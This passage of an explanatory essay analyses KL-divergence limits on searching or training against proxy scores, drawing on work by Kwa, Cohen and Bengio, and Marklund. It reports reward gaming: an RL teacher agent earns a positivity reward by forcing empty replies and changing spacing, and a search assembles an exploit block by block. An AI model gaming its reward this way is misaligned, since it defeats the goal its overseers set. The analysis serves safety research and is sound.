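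q ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

The KL cap is weak because p appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing p from one in a billion to one in a billion billion only halves the maximum risk. The density-ratio limit is proportional to p, so a bad outcome that is a thousand times rarer has a thousandth of the maximum risk.

The table applies this to an outcome with a base probability of one in a billion. The last column gives the exact maximum rather than the slightly looser cap.

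| n | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Highest risk under best-of-n | Highest risk for any search with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.0000002% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.00001% | 20% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.006% | 52% |

At a divergence of 10 nats, best-of-n keeps the risk of the bad outcome below about 0.006%. A search that returned the bad outcome 52% of the time and an ordinary base-model output otherwise would have the same divergence but more than 8,000 times the risk.

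Keeping the risk of this outcome below 1% would require a KL limit of about 0.15 nats, which is stricter than best-of-2. With a limit of 10 nats, the risk would stay below 1% only if the outcome's base probability were below about 10⁻⁴³⁷. A single long text can be that improbable, but a disaster that the model could write in many different ways probably isn't.

With sequential search, the density ratio may no longer give a useful limit on the risk. The earlier blockwise search, which chose among 16 candidates for each of eight blocks, can make an output up to 16⁸ ≈ 4.3 billion times as probable. For an outcome with a one-in-a-billion probability under the base model, the resulting limit is above 100%. The search's KL divergence is at most 14.7 nats, which still limits the risk to about 74%.

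The actual risk can also be high, as in the earlier example of a search that built an exploit line by line. If the base model has a 0.075 probability of writing each of an exploit's eight blocks, its probability of writing the whole exploit is about one in a billion. With a rating model that always rates the exploit's next block highest, the blockwise search completes the exploit in 6.7% of runs, while best-of-16 returns it at most once in about 60 million runs.

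### Scores with rare, enormous errors

A search might use its allowed KL divergence to make one rare output more likely if that output's proxy score is enormous. Kwa and colleagues prove that this takes almost no divergence when the scores have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding a given score falls more slowly than any exponential as that score rises.

Suppose the base model's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, so one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A new distribution could raise that share to 1% by multiplying the probability of each such output by the same factor and lowering the probability of the rest. Outputs that score above 1,000 average 1,500, so the average score across all outputs rises by about 15. The table shows what happens at higher scores.

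| Scores above | Base probability | New probability | Gain in average proxy score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.0001% | 1,500 | 0.00005 |

The gain grows while the divergence shrinks. If the new distribution gives scores above t a probability of c/t, the average score rises by at least about c, because each of those outputs scores more than t. The KL divergence is at most about

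(c/t) × ln( 1 / P(score > t) )

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the product goes to zero as t increases. This holds for any c, so the proxy score can rise without limit. With the lighter tail e^(−t), the logarithm equals t, and the divergence stays near c nats however large t gets.

The true score hardly changes, because almost all the outputs are the same as before. In the last row, only one output in a million is different. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true scores have a light tail, the gain in average true score goes to zero along with the divergence. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but in their theorems the term means that optimisation achieves nothing, and the high-scoring outputs could be harmless nonsense.

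These distributions also have huge density ratios. The one in the first row makes some outputs 10 million times as probable as under the base model. Best-of-n needs at least 10 million draws to do that, although the blockwise search could do it with fewer. A chi-squared limit would also rule out these distributions, since the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 in the first row and 10¹⁵ in the last.

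But limiting the density ratio doesn't make the search useful. Kwa and colleagues also consider selecting outputs whose proxy scores pass a threshold, as a quantilizer does. They assume that the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error with a much heavier tail than the true score. As the threshold rises, the average true score of the selected outputs returns to the base model's average, because an extreme proxy score almost always comes from an extreme error.

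Suppose true scores follow a standard normal distribution, and proxy scores equal true scores except that one output in 10,000, chosen at random, gets an extra 100 points. The top 1% of outputs by proxy score have an average true score of about 2.6. The top 0.01% are almost all inflated outputs, and their average true score is about 0.

### Light tails and bounded scores

Kwa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion when the errors are independent of the true scores and both have light tails. As the KL penalty weakens, the average true score rises without limit if the possible true scores have no maximum. The KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by e^(proxy score/β), which equals e^(error/β) × e^(true score/β). When error and true score are independent, the second factor raises the average true score whatever the errors are.

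For example, if the proxy score is the sum of the true score and an independent error, each with a standard normal distribution, a search with 10 nats of divergence can raise the average true score by 3.2 standard deviations. The proxy score rises twice as much, so half its gain is error, but the outputs are still much better than the base model's.

Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example with light tails and an error that averages zero at every true score. True scores follow a standard normal distribution. The error has a variance of 4 for outputs with true scores between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. A very high proxy score then almost always comes from a lucky middling output, because truly excellent outputs are rarer still. The average true score therefore stays bounded as the threshold rises. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it should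 be 1, because outputs near the top of the noisy range need the least luck.)

To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters. For 16,000 answers written by Llama 7B-chat, Starling's scores looked roughly normal, which means a light tail. For random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores were approximately normal, while the shape of Starling's distribution was ambiguous. The strange high-scoring sequence described earlier didn't score nearly high enough to make up for its improbability.

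This is some evidence against heavy tails, but 16,000 samples provide little information about outputs with a probability of one in a billion. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they measured total scores rather than errors, and that the errors probably aren't independent of true quality. They think this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall even though reward models appear to have light tails.

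In a forum discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one commenter expected true value to be about as heavy-tailed as error, so that an enormous proxy score would quite often reflect enormous true value. The commenter also concluded that we can predict almost nothing without independence.

A bounded score prevents the unlimited gain. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a search that weights outputs by e^(score/β) can't have a density ratio above e^(1/β). With β = 0.1, this limit is about 22,000, so an outcome with a base probability of one in a billion has a probability of at most 0.0022% under the search. The limit rises quickly as β falls, and with β = 0.04 it is about 72 billion, which is too high to constrain the probability of that outcome.

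The share of tests a program passes is already bounded. Open-ended scores, such as how much faster a program runs, are more of a concern because a bug in the timing code could produce an enormous speed-up. Clipping the score would help, but Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can misspecify the goal, for example by giving a stock-trading agent no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

### Simple habits that cost little divergence

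So far we have treated the base model as trustworthy, but it only imitates people and may give some probability to things they would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to the base model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

Suppose a programmer never deletes a user's files, and a model of that programmer deletes them once in 1,000 times. The programmer's KL divergence from the model is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A search that behaves exactly like the model has zero divergence from it, but it deletes files once in 1,000 times, so its divergence from the programmer, who never does, is infinite.

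Their main theorem is about an idealised imitator, Solomonoff induction, which uses every computable explanation of the data, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. For any explanation of how people behave, a variant makes the same predictions until some new event happens, then predicts that people will start maximising a particular score. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, it gets at least 2^(−Δ) times as much weight as the original. Past data can't lower its weight relative to the original, because both make the same predictions until the event happens.

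Once the event happens, the imitator gives a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) to the whole sequence of actions the score-maximising agent would then take. An agent that adopts this behaviour therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits in total over all its remaining actions. The extra length Δ is the combined length of short descriptions of the score, the event and a target score, plus a constant for the code that searches for a good plan.

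This limit doesn't depend on how well the people behaved or how long the agent runs. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple new events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

The constant matters more than Cohen and colleagues suggest. They call it small because it covers only the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, but that code would probably take over 1,000 bits, or about 700 nats. The theorem therefore does little to undermine a 10-nat limit on a single answer. It is a much bigger problem for an agent allowed 0.05 nats per token over a million tokens, since its total budget is 50,000 nats.

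Much simpler behaviour can require far less divergence, as their experiment showed. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. The agent was a separate network that took the internal activations of Mixtral, an open language model, as input. Mixtral played the student, and the agent got a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, and the agent's design kept its total KL divergence from Mixtral within a fixed limit.

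With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then gave empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, it couldn't force silence every time but did so fairly often. In both cases it used most of the budget on the first few replies.

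A language model tends to continue a pattern once it has started, so later empty replies add very little to the divergence. Suppose the base model gives the first empty reply a probability of 0.01, the next 0.1, the one after that 0.5, and every later one 0.99. A search that always produces fifty empty replies in a row then diverges from the base model by 8.1 nats, and the first three replies account for 7.6 of those.

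GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and usually chose the teacher with the smaller divergence. The 95% confidence intervals extend 2 to 5 percentage points in either direction.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model or 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model or 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
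| 10-nat agent or 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also made the conversations longer without changing the total KL budget, which lowered the divergence per token. With a budget of 10 nats, empty replies were about as frequent as before, and with 20 nats they were more frequent. They therefore advise developers to track total KL divergence instead of divergence per token. A total of 20 nats spread over 256 tokens is only 0.08 nats per token, but it is enough to guarantee something that the base model does once in 485 million attempts.

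The experiment tested only part of the theory, and the behaviour it produced, a teacher staying silent, is not catastrophic. The theorem is about behaviour that is simple because it maximises the score, whereas silence is simple whatever the score. The agent also learned this behaviour through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that beam or evolutionary search would find it. A search that builds on its own earlier text could still benefit from the same pattern, because most of its divergence from the base model also occurs at the start.

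### Capability and information about the goal

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two ways of acting without the right information.

An agent that knows nothing about the world or the goal acts like an untrained neural network. A robot controlled this way falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. An agent that knows the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, so its true score is far lower than the first agent's. A catastrophe is an average true score below a threshold chosen between these two scores.

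For a perfectly capable agent, they prove that avoiding catastrophe requires

information in the proxy ≥ (1/a) × KL( V ‖ W )

Here V is the safety threshold and W is slightly above the average true score from pursuing an arbitrary goal. The KL divergence is between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and W. The term a is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the worlds it might be in. The division by a is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be achievable, so the proxy has to identify a safe outcome for each of about 1/a situations.

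With V = 0.5 and W = 0.001, the KL divergence is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits (half a megabyte) of information about the true goal, which is a lot to write by hand but not much for a dataset.

The formula counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it fully. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about ten bits are enough. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is prohibitive, but they rely on the size of a full description, which might be terabytes for one outcome, and on the proxy needing perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured the numbers that determine how demanding the theorem is.

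The theorem also assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about other blackouts. A variant allows perfect generalisation within groups of outcomes, but none between groups. Human preferences are much more regular than either version assumes.

Their result on limiting capability is more encouraging. They consider an agent that maximises

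λ × average proxy score − KL(agent ‖ reference)

where the reference picks at random among the best plans available to someone who knows nothing about the world or the goal. As long as some of these plans really are better than others, even a tiny amount of information is enough for some proxy to be useful. With the right proxy and the right λ, the agent does better on the true goal than any uninformed plan. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law".

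For small λ, the change in the average true score is roughly λ times the covariance of the proxy and true scores under the reference, so any positively correlated proxy helps at first. The theorem proves only that a suitable λ exists, so an engineer can't use it to decide where to stop.

The reference also differs from a language model. Its uninformed plans are safe because they are incompetent, but a modern base model has learned a great deal about software and the world, and may give a working plan for disaster a much higher probability than an untrained network would. If so, the same KL budget permits a higher probability of disaster with a more capable base model. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could also keep updating the proxy while the agent acts, instead of fixing it in advance as their theorems assume.

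### A base model that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference for the KL limit, the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator keeps every still reasonably plausible explanation of how the person it imitates behaves, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those explanations gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

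Suppose three explanations are still plausible for how a programmer would write the sorting function:

| What the function does | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the built-in sort | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Runs a buggy loop | 0.29 | 0.399 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Returns an empty list | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for help | | | | 0.11 |

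If the correct explanation is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A search therefore diverges at least as much from the imitator as from the person, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. If the person would never return an empty list, a search with finite divergence from the imitator never returns one either. The KL limit also applies to things the person does very rarely, but a limit of 10 nats could let a search raise a probability of one in a billion to 52%.

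Nobody can run this imitator exactly, because it has to consider every computable explanation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on the approximation where a catastrophe is possible. They prove that the requests for help become rarer over time, though a person has to remain available.

A commenter in the forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another pointed out that people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. A search limited in this way might have to ask for help before returning a correct sorting algorithm that no programmer would have written.
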